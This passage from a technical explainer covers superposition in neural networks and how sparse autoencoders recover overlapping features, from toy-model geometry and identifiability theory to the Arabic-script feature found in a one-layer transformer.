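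Many of these shapes are solutions of the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. The connection comes from the loss. Suppose that every represented feature has a direction of length 1, the biases are zero, and only one feature is active at a time. The error that depends on the arrangement is then proportional to the sum, over all pairs of features, of

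ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Each direction is a point on a sphere, and two points repel each other only if they are less than 90 degrees apart.

This suggests why the average stays at 1/2. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and opposite pairs along m perpendicular axes reach that limit. Thirty dimensions can therefore hold 60 features as opposite pairs without positive interference, compared with 45 in triangles or 40 in tetrahedra. Adding a 61st feature would cause some positive interference, like that between neighbors in a pentagon.

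The shapes mostly lie in subspaces at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. For example, the Thomson solution for five points is a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. If five features shared these three dimensions equally, each would have D = 3/5. The networks instead had features at 2/3 and 1/2, the values for a triangle and a pair in separate subspaces.

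Small differences between features distort the shapes they form. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of features, each active 5% of the time, then changed the frequency of one of them. Making it more frequent pushed the other four away, and making it rarer brought them closer. When it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

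A different loss can change the shapes altogether. According to Shi and colleagues, the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues favors one large block of overlapping features when the ReLU model forms several small shapes. The exact shapes may also matter less in large networks, where Cowsik and colleagues found that individual overlaps hardly affect the loss.

### What correlations change

Some features tend to occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes in images, and others rarely do, such as French and Korean in a passage of text. Elhage and colleagues imitated both cases. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether the features are all active or all inactive, and each active feature then gets its own random value. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

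Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, and each is active with probability p. If they are never active together, opposite directions reconstruct both exactly. If they are always active together, opposite directions leave each output off by the smaller of the two values, for a loss of p/3. In that case, Tom McGrath's averaging arrangement, which sets both weights to 1/√2 and keeps only the sum of the two features, cuts the loss to p/12.

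The trained networks followed this logic. They stored features that never occur together in opposite directions where they could. For correlated features, the arrangement depended on how much room there was:

1. With enough room, the directions were at right angles, so the features didn't interfere.
2. With less room, the directions were side by side, so any interference was positive.
3. With too little room even for that, the features merged into their first principal component, the single direction that captures most of their variation. For two equally important features a and b, this is (a + b)/√2.

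In one experiment, a network stored two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. It usually arranged them as an octahedron, with one feature at each end of three perpendicular axes. Each axis paired a feature from one set with a feature from the other, so the features within each set were at right angles to each other.

In another experiment, six features in three correlated pairs had to share two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the two members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged. When the features were very frequent, the network did the same as principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation. Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition works better for sparser features and PCA for more correlated ones, with mixtures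 of the two in between.

In larger networks, features in a correlated set were nearly perpendicular to each other even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If the same is true of language models, a method such as PCA might work on a narrow kind of text, where most of the active features belong to one set. Elhage and colleagues point out that this wouldn't be enough for safety, which requires an account that holds for all inputs. Correlations also make it harder to detect polysemantic neurons by comparing models. The comparison would work if features were grouped at random, because the groupings would differ between models, but models trained on similar data may well group the same features together.

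### Jumps and memorization during training

The shapes form in steps. In one network whose features all ended in opposite pairs, the dimensionalities of some features jumped from one value to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly each time. McGrath's exact solution of the two-feature case may explain this, because the loss sometimes has two separate minima and the network can move from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such jumps. The octahedron network also started with a linear solution like PCA before it reached the better nonlinear one.

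All these networks were trained on a fresh random input at every step. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. The data had 10,000 features, about 10 of them active in each example, and the network had only two dimensions to represent them. They rescaled every example to the same length to make memorization easier.

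With few training examples, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. This makes sense because two examples never occur together, so they behave like perfectly anticorrelated features. With about 5,000 examples or more, the network instead stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these two ranges, the arrangement was messy, and the error on new data rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent.

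Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced these three stages, although his networks needed about 20,000 examples to form the pentagon. He also varied the sparsity and found that networks switched to storing features once each feature had appeared roughly 10 times in the data. Henighan and colleagues expect their account of memorization to be too simple for real models, but it shows that a regular arrangement need not represent general features of the data.

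### Clusters in language models

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably occur in real networks. They were much less sure that the geometry and the jumps during training would. They wrote that the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

In the first detailed look at a language model, Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract directions from a one-layer transformer and found that the directions formed tight clusters. For example, several directions for Arabic script were close together, as were several for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. If low interference alone determined the arrangement, these directions should have been far apart.

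Bricken and colleagues suggest that features cluster partly because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, several features might fire on periods in different contexts, but all should raise the probability of a space followed by a capital letter. Similar directions produce similar effects on the output, so the overlap is useful here. The toy models could not show this because each feature had its own output. Their correlated features also tended to be active at the same times, but the strengths of their activations were not correlated. The clusters are weaker evidence than the toy results because the model's true features are unknown.

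In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used known features, as in a toy model, but took the correlations between them from real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the ReLU output model had to reconstruct that input.

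With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. No two words shared an output, so correlations alone can produce clusters. The experiment doesn't test whether shared effects on the output add to the clustering in language models.

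The clusters form because interference between correlated features can help. Suppose two words always appear together and the network gives both the weight 1/√2 in the same dimension. When they appear, each output receives 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas they would add up to 2 if each word had its own dimension. Weight decay therefore favors the shared arrangement.

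Real words are less perfectly correlated, so the network also needs the ReLU. When only the word "Beatles" was active, the network barely reconstructed it. Words that often appear near it, such as the band members' surnames, raised the output for "Beatles". In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better than when it was active alone. When the other words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

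The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, because each month appears most often near its neighbors. A linear readout recovered 98% of their variance, although no two of their directions were at right angles. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Recovering that much for another 4,073 words required a nonlinear readout.

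These results extend the earlier toy experiments more than they contradict them. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on 12 artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that can hold 12 features without positive interference. In the Wikipedia networks, the months moved toward right angles to each other as the width grew, while Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. However, these networks only reconstructed lists of words, and Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a full theory of when networks rely more on helpful interference than on filtering.

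### Do some features need more than one dimension?

The features described so far each have one direction, but *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes a broader form of superposition in which a feature can occupy a small subspace. The paper tests for irreducible features, which can't be split into simpler features that either vary independently or never occur together. It found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

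Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) also found in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that moving an activation in Mistral 7B around the circle changed the probabilities the model gave to day or month names, so the model's predictions depend on position on the circle. It is less clear whether the points between two days mean anything. If they don't, the circle could be seven ordinary features whose directions happen to form a ring, like the months in the Wikipedia networks.

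*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles reflect continuous time, so that early times shift a day toward the previous day and late times shift it toward the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found little support for it. Clock times shifted the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

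They then took sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway toward the next or previous day. This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction that separates early from late times, and lies outside the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

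With ordinary web text, too, few activations fell between the days. Different contexts shifted the activations for all seven days together, and after Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. They caution that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as color might behave differently.

Prieto and colleagues describe another way a circle can arise without superposition. A network trained to add numbers on a clock face needs the sine and cosine of an angle. If it stores these as two ordinary features, plotting one against the other gives a circle, even if no inputs are correlated. They also trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two coordinate directions in the city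 embeddings, and to 22% when they removed those two directions instead.

The best evidence for a curved feature in a language model comes from how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the current line. The model needs this count to decide where to break lines in text of a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance.

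Replacing the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for a different count changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line. Removing the same dimensions hurt its predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else.

A curve is a sensible compromise because it lets later parts of the model pick out intermediate values with only a few dimensions. Using 150 perpendicular directions would waste dimensions. On a single straight line, a dot product with any direction can only rise or fall steadily with the count, so no neuron could respond most strongly to a count of 42. Almost every token has a character count, so this information is far from sparse, which makes it harder for other features to share its dimensions.

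The curve can also be described in terms of single directions. Gurnee and colleagues found ten learned features that respond to overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and together the ten reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. The researchers regard the two descriptions as complementary. The curve makes the computation easier to follow, but finding it takes more of a researcher's time and may be difficult for concepts without an obvious scale.

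The choice between the two descriptions affects how many features a layer seems to contain. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if only one direction may be active at a time, the number of directions needed to cover a circle grows at least in inverse proportion to the permitted error. Two directions are enough if both can be active at once. A method that strongly favors few active directions may therefore break one circular feature into many pieces. However, several directions may better describe a concept like the days of the week, since the model seems to represent the days as separate states.

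## How can a sparse autoencoder recover overlapping features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers overlapping features by learning a large set of directions and rebuilding each activation vector from only a few of them. On synthetic activations with known features, the learned directions came close to the true ones. This is not guaranteed in general, because other directions can sometimes rebuild the activations just as well. Theorems rule this out only under certain conditions, including that any two features rarely occur together, which is probably false of text.

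### From dictionary learning to an autoencoder

Given only a set of activation vectors, dictionary learning looks for directions d₁, …, d_M and non-negative activations f₁, …, f_M such that

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_Md_M

with only a few nonzero activations for each h. The directions and the offset b are the same for every input, while the activations change. Classical algorithms alternate between two steps. They hold the directions fixed and search for the best sparse activations for each input, then hold the activations fixed and improve the directions.

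The search takes many steps for every input. An SAE replaces it with an encoder that computes all the activations in one pass, and training adjusts the encoder and the directions together. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, each activation vector goes through three steps:

1. Subtract the decoder bias b.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix E, add the encoder bias c and apply a ReLU. This gives the activations of the learned features, f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c).
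3. Multiply each activation by its direction, add up the results and add b back. This gives the reconstruction, ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_Md_M.

The directions are the columns of the decoder matrix. Training minimizes the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + … + f_M)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and its coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The aim is a low L0, meaning few active units, but L0 doesn't change when an activation shrinks slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty falls steadily as an activation shrinks, which pushes weak activations to zero.

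Every decoder column has length 1. Without this constraint, training could halve all the activations and double the length of every column, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the features that stay active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that one unit has to reconstruct a feature with the value x and nothing else is active. It minimizes

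(x − f)² + λf

The slope with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at f = x − λ/2. With x = 2 and λ = 1, the best activation is 1.5. Any x below λ/2 gives an activation of zero. The decoder can't compensate for this shrinkage, because its columns have a fixed length. Several later activation functions reduce the shrinkage by determining whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength.

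### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what the encoder can and can't do. Take three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. If the true feature values are (1, 0.5, 0), the activation vector is h = d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (0.75, 0.43).

The simplest encoder reuses the decoder directions and has no biases, so it takes the dot product of h with each direction. The results are 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the first feature, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second and −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75 for the third. After the ReLU, the output is (0.75, 0, 0), which underestimates the first feature and misses the second.

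A search does better. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three values leaves h unchanged. The candidates are therefore (1 + t, 0.5 + t, t), where t must be at least 0 to keep every value non-negative. The sum of the values is 1.5 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so the smallest non-negative solution is exactly (1, 0.5, 0). The search has to exclude negative values because it would otherwise return (0.5, 0, −0.5), whose absolute values add up to only 1.

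This search requires an exact reconstruction. Minimizing the SAE's loss instead gives activations of (1 − λ, 0.5 − λ, 0) when λ is below 0.5. Both nonzero activations shrink twice as much as a single unit's would, because d₁ and d₂ partly cancel, so reducing both causes less error.

An encoder with its own weights can also recover the features of this input in one pass. It can detect feature 1 with the weights (1, 0.58), which are at right angles to d₂, and feature 2 with (0, 1.15), which are at right angles to d₁. It still uses d₃ for feature 3. The first two features then don't interfere with each other, and the output is (1, 0.5, 0). The decoder still needs the original directions to rebuild h, so the encoder and decoder weights have to differ.

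| True values | Encoder reusing the decoder directions | Encoder adjusted for features 1 and 2 | Smallest non-negative solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.75, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

The adjusted encoder does worse when feature 1 occurs with feature 3. No choice of weights handles both pairs, because the weights for feature 1 would have to be at right angles to both d₂ and d₃, and no direction in the plane is. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this. If there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, an encoder with one matrix and one nonlinearity can't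 match the best sparse search on every input.

The search also fails on the last row, an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). All three features are active, so subtracting 0.3 from each gives a sparser explanation of the same vector. The same ambiguity made dark red and salmon indistinguishable in the color example.

Trained SAEs use their separate encoder weights. For example, three of the clustered base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found have encoder weights that point further apart than their decoder directions, which helps to distinguish them. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer language model and found that the median cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1) between a unit's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

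### Why not use a stronger decoder?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods but preferred the SAE because it can train on billions of activation vectors, which they thought necessary for finding rare features in a large and varied collection of text. They also worried that an iterative search might be "too strong" and recover features that the model can't access. The SAE's one-pass encoder is less likely to do this because it is about as limited as a transformer layer.

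The worry is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy. A model with many layers could read a feature in several steps, so a one-pass encoder might be too weak. O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. More powerful encoders inferred the true values considerably better with little extra computation. On activations from GPT-2, encoders with additional layers produced more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs. So a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily produce meaningless features, though the model may not use a feature even if it is interpretable.

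### Recovering known features

The three-direction example assumes that the decoder already has the right directions. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether training finds those directions. They had thought that an SAE might well reach a low loss with the wrong ones.

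They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and generated synthetic activation vectors, each a weighted sum of about five directions on average. To make the data more realistic, they gave the features different frequencies and made some more likely to occur together. The SAE received only the resulting vectors.

Their score was the mean max cosine similarity. For each true direction Wᵢ, they found the most similar learned direction and then averaged over the n true features:

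(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(Wᵢ, dⱼ)

A perfect match scores 1, while 512 random directions would score about 0.2 here. The score does not penalize duplicates or meaningless extra units, because it counts only the best match for each true feature.

With as many units as true features, the SAE recovered the directions well for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. If the coefficient was too low, the SAE could still reconstruct the data accurately while getting the directions wrong, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Recovery remained almost complete with up to eight times as many units as features, which is encouraging because nobody knows the right number of units for a language model.

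Larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients, partly because the loss divided the L1 penalty by the number of units. Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each active unit. Sharkey later called this division a mistake that had made good settings harder to find.

For a language model, the score is unavailable because there are no known directions to compare with. The researchers therefore looked for signs of good settings that they could measure without them:

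- **Dead units.** These are units that never activate. In the toy data they appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high.
- **Flat regions in the loss.** Around the best settings, the reconstruction error and the L1 term changed little as the coefficient rose.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** Two SAEs that have both found the true features should have similar directions, whereas two that have failed will probably fail differently.

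The results were much less clear on a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead units, the loss had no obvious best region, and SAEs of different sizes often learned different features. The lack of dead units suggested, very tentatively, that the model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough, and regretted publishing that number because many readers took it too seriously.

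*Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describes the follow-up from early 2023. They used a much smaller model, still with six layers but with a residual stream only 16 wide and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They also made the toy data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two. The toy and language-model plots now looked much more alike, and they tentatively estimated that the layer they studied had between 512 and 1,024 features. Because both the data and the model had changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the earlier mismatch was due to short training.

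They labeled a random sample of 31 learned features. Some had clear meanings, such as a period after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", or the first 9 in years like 1985. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, including one that responded to both equations and words about the brain. From such labels, they estimated that about 600 features were easy to name.

The original code was proprietary, so other researchers rewrote the toy experiment in 2023, reproduced its main results and released their code. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the experiment. These replications make the toy result fairly secure, but they don't independently test the result on the language model.

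### A recipe from a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues developed a fuller recipe for training an SAE on the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer. They ran the transformer on 40 million passages and saved the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, which gave them 10 billion vectors. They then trained the SAE for a million steps of 8,192 vectors each, using just over 8 billion of the vectors and repeating none.

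The large dataset mainly helps with rare features. A feature active on one token in a million appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion vectors, but only about 15 times in 15 million, roughly the number of vectors Conjecture had used. Bricken and colleagues judged that more data made the learned features sharper and easier to interpret. They also shuffled the vectors so that every batch mixed many passages, because repeated data and too many tokens from one passage tended to produce more dead units.

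Subtracting the decoder bias before the encoder, called a pre-encoder bias, accounts for the average activation. The neurons' outputs are never negative after the ReLU, so their average is well above zero. Without the bias, some learned features would have to be active on nearly every input just to rebuild that average. In "Towards Monosemanticity", the bias starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The paper's SAEs didn't behave as expected on toy problems until the bias was added.

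Bricken and colleagues also made a smaller change to how the columns are kept at unit length. Rescaling the columns after each step discards part of the update that the Adam algorithm has already counted in its running averages. So before Adam used the gradient, they removed the part that would change a column's length. This lowered the loss slightly.

Dead units needed a more drastic repair. If a unit's input to the ReLU is negative for every vector, its gradient is zero, so ordinary training can't revive it. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they identified every unit that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors, and resampled it as follows:

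1. Measure the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
2. Pick one of these inputs for each dead unit, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
3. Rescale that input to length 1 and use it as the unit's decoder direction.
4. Use the same direction for the encoder weights, but at only a fifth of the average length for live units, and set the encoder bias to zero.
5. Reset Adam's running averages for the changed weights.

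Resampling restarts each dead unit on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. The unit's small encoder weights keep its first activations weak, so it disturbs the other units less. Resampling reduced the loss and increased the number of features that were probably interpretable. But it also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

Theory also offers a reason why resampling can help. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that has two units, lets only the more active one fire, and is trained on two features at right angles. One unit can respond to both features and reconstruct each as their average, while the other is dead. The gradient is then zero, so training stops, although giving each feature its own unit would reduce the loss to zero.

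The loss doesn't show whether the live units are meaningful, so Bricken and colleagues also plotted a histogram of feature densities, the share of tokens on which each unit is active. On a logarithmic scale, the densities often formed two clusters, in one case around one in 10 million and one in 100,000. Almost all the features in the higher-density cluster were interpretable, and almost none in the other were. The histogram therefore let them quickly compare training settings before reading any examples.

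They think the units that fire very rarely are an artifact of SAE training, since longer training killed more of them. Nanda's SAE had no dead units, but more than half formed a cluster that rarely fired, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights. The same direction appeared with different random seeds, which suggests it reflected something in the model, though Nanda couldn't say what it meant.

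Bricken and colleagues did not test each part of the recipe separately. They added the parts at different times, and the parts can affect one another, so the evidence for some of them is anecdotal.

### When do the data determine the true directions?

Even perfect training could not identify the true directions if several dictionaries explained the activations equally well. Researchers call the directions identifiable if only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order of the features and their scale. Hillar and Sommer (2011) showed in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the directions are identifiable if the data are sparse enough and include enough different combinations of features. Any method that reconstructs such data within the sparsity limit must find the true directions and activations.

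An SAE does not fully satisfy the premise of the uniqueness theorems, because it reconstructs the data only approximately and its encoder can't always find the right activations. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that this may be why SAEs can learn different features from one run to the next.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the true features. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has three units with directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If its encoder uses the same directions, the SAE reconstructs every combination of the two features exactly, but no unit matches either feature. Tang and colleagues prove that when an SAE has more units than there are features, some solutions reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true feature. Their analysis assumes that at most one feature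 is active on average, and it omits the L1 penalty.

The penalty can favor the true directions only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the rotated units have a total activation of 1.41 whenever either feature is active. The true directions have a total of 1 when one feature is active and 2 when both are. The rotated units therefore have a lower average penalty if both features are active more than 0.71 times as often as exactly one is.

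*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires that features rarely occur together. With n features, the share of any feature's occurrences that also contain some other given feature must be well below 1/√n. The paper also requires that each input contain only a few features, that features have a substantial average strength when active, and that their directions be nearly perpendicular. Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and explain the same data have nearly the same directions, except that one may split a feature into several parts.

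In a test of the co-occurrence condition with 256 features in 48 dimensions and at most three active at a time, recovery fell sharply as the largest co-occurrence approached 1/16, as the theory predicts. For 10,000 features, the threshold would be 1%. Many pairs of features in text almost certainly exceed this threshold, such as "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a new training method recovers all the features under suitable conditions. The method adjusts each unit's bias until the unit is active on a chosen share of inputs. The proof applies to a simplified version with fixed biases and random feature directions, so it doesn't cover the training method Bricken and colleagues used.

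Cui and colleagues studied SAEs that reuse the decoder directions in the encoder and have neither biases nor an L1 penalty. They proved that the true directions are the only optimal solution if the SAE has as many units as there are features, the features are so sparse that almost every input has at most one active feature, and no two directions have a positive dot product. A space of m dimensions has room for at most 2m such directions, so the theorem can't apply to a layer with thousands of features and only 512 dimensions.

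Even if an SAE finds the right directions, it may not determine which features are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can both reconstruct the data within the permitted error while activating different units. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes no assumptions about true sparse features and studies the properties any optimal dictionary must have. This approach could help interpret SAEs trained on data that aren't really sparse, but it doesn't identify a model's features.

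Training can also fail to find good directions when they exist. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with combinations of features that were absent from training, and the SAEs did badly. An encoder can adapt to the combinations it has seen, but replacing it with an iterative search did not solve the problem, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. With the true directions, the same search recovered the features almost perfectly. Classical dictionary learning found better directions than the SAEs in small problems, but both methods failed when the number of features was large.

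## What did the decomposition of a one-layer transformer find?

Bricken and colleagues split the activity of 512 neurons into several thousand learned features. Most of the features they scored had a clear meaning, but they could not identify one for the typical neuron. The evidence is strongest for a few hand-picked features, such as one for Arabic script, and much weaker on how much of the layer's computation the learned features account for.

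### The transformer and its dictionaries

The transformer has a residual stream of width 128 and an MLP with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They then used the recipe described above to train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on its MLP activations. They mostly analyzed one SAE with 4,096 units, an expansion factor of 8.

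Bricken and colleagues summarize the result as more than 4,000 features, which slightly overstates the count. Of the 4,096 units, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The later analyses exclude both groups, which leaves 3,636.

Even that number is weak evidence about the transformer, because the experimenter chooses how many units an SAE has. A large dictionary doesn't prove superposition either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features from a network without superposition. The case for the learned features therefore depends on what each one responds to and what it does.

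Bricken and colleagues had hoped to find a single measure of whether an SAE was working. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and its activations, but this sometimes favored SAEs with hundreds of active units per token over sparser ones. It also didn't match how interpretable the features seemed, so they used several tests instead.

SAE training uses only the MLP's activations, not the weights after the MLP or the model's predictions, so an SAE could in principle learn a pattern that the model ignores. If a unit that fires on Arabic text also makes the model predict Arabic text, that is good evidence that the model uses that unit.

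### The Arabic-script feature

To check what the feature responds to, the researchers needed a separate measure of whether a piece of text is in Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. They gave each string s the score

log [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ]

which is positive if the string is more common in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule, this equals

log [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]

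They set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string is in the Arabic parts of Unicode, the standard list of characters, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is 0.13%, a fully Arabic string scores about 6.6, and a string with any non-Arabic character scores about −16. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, so for each of these fragments they set P(Arabic | s) to the share of its occurrences that are in Arabic text.

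Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises as the feature activates more strongly, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

The weak activations on other text have three possible causes. The score may be wrong, since it counts spaces and punctuation inside an Arabic passage as non-Arabic. The transformer may not identify the script reliably, which is plausible for such a weak model. Or the SAE may have too few units, so that features without a unit of their own appear as weak activity in other units. Bricken and colleagues don't separate the three, but they point out that weak activations matter less, because a feature's effect on the logits in a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation. When they weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came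 from Arabic text.

The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different learned feature, also specific to Arabic script, fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the main feature fires only on the second, and another feature fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the main feature's activation and the Arabic score, with negative scores set to zero, was 0.74. Firing on non-Arabic text lowers this correlation, and so does missing Arabic text, even where another feature fires instead.

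The next step was to find how the feature affects the model's predictions. Multiplying its direction by the MLP's second matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, with an approximation for layer normalization, gives a logit weight for each token in the vocabulary. The logit weight is how much the feature raises or lowers that token's logit per unit of activation. Most of the weights were close to zero. A small, separate group of tokens had weights far above zero, and these were Arabic characters and the fragments that begin them.

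The weights near zero are not exactly zero, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that interference is the cause. Thousands of features act on the output through a residual stream with only 128 dimensions, so each feature probably has small effects on unrelated tokens.

Logit weights could still exaggerate a feature's importance, because the feature might fire too weakly to matter, or only where other parts of the model have already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely. To test this, the researchers ablated the feature. They ran the transformer up to the MLP, subtracted the feature's direction times its activation from the activation vector, and ran the rest of the model. This changes only that feature, because everything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place.

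In a short passage where the feature was active on every token, ablating it made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens but better at predicting a period, which Arabic shares with other scripts. In passages where the feature was about half as active, it also helped the model predict Arabic, but to a lesser extent.

They also tried the reverse of the ablation. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model wrote Arabic script instead of continuing to count. The result is striking, but in a one-layer transformer it adds little to what the logit weights already show, because little comes between the MLP and the output. The ablation is more informative because it uses ordinary Arabic text and the activations that occur naturally on it.

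Finally, the SAE does not seem to have simply rediscovered a neuron for Arabic. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20, which consisted of one Arabic text, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have weights with an absolute value of at least 0.1. The three weights largest in absolute value are negative, so the feature's strongest effect on individual neurons is to lower their activations.

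The neuron whose activity best matches the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. This fits the toy models, in which overlap does the least harm when features rarely occur together. Someone who studied the model one neuron at a time would probably never have noticed the Arabic feature. The researchers also found a close match for it in a second transformer trained from a different random seed.

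### DNA, Hebrew and base64

Bricken and colleagues repeated these tests on three more features, using a suitable score for each kind of text.

| Feature | Correlation with text score | Most correlated neuron | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
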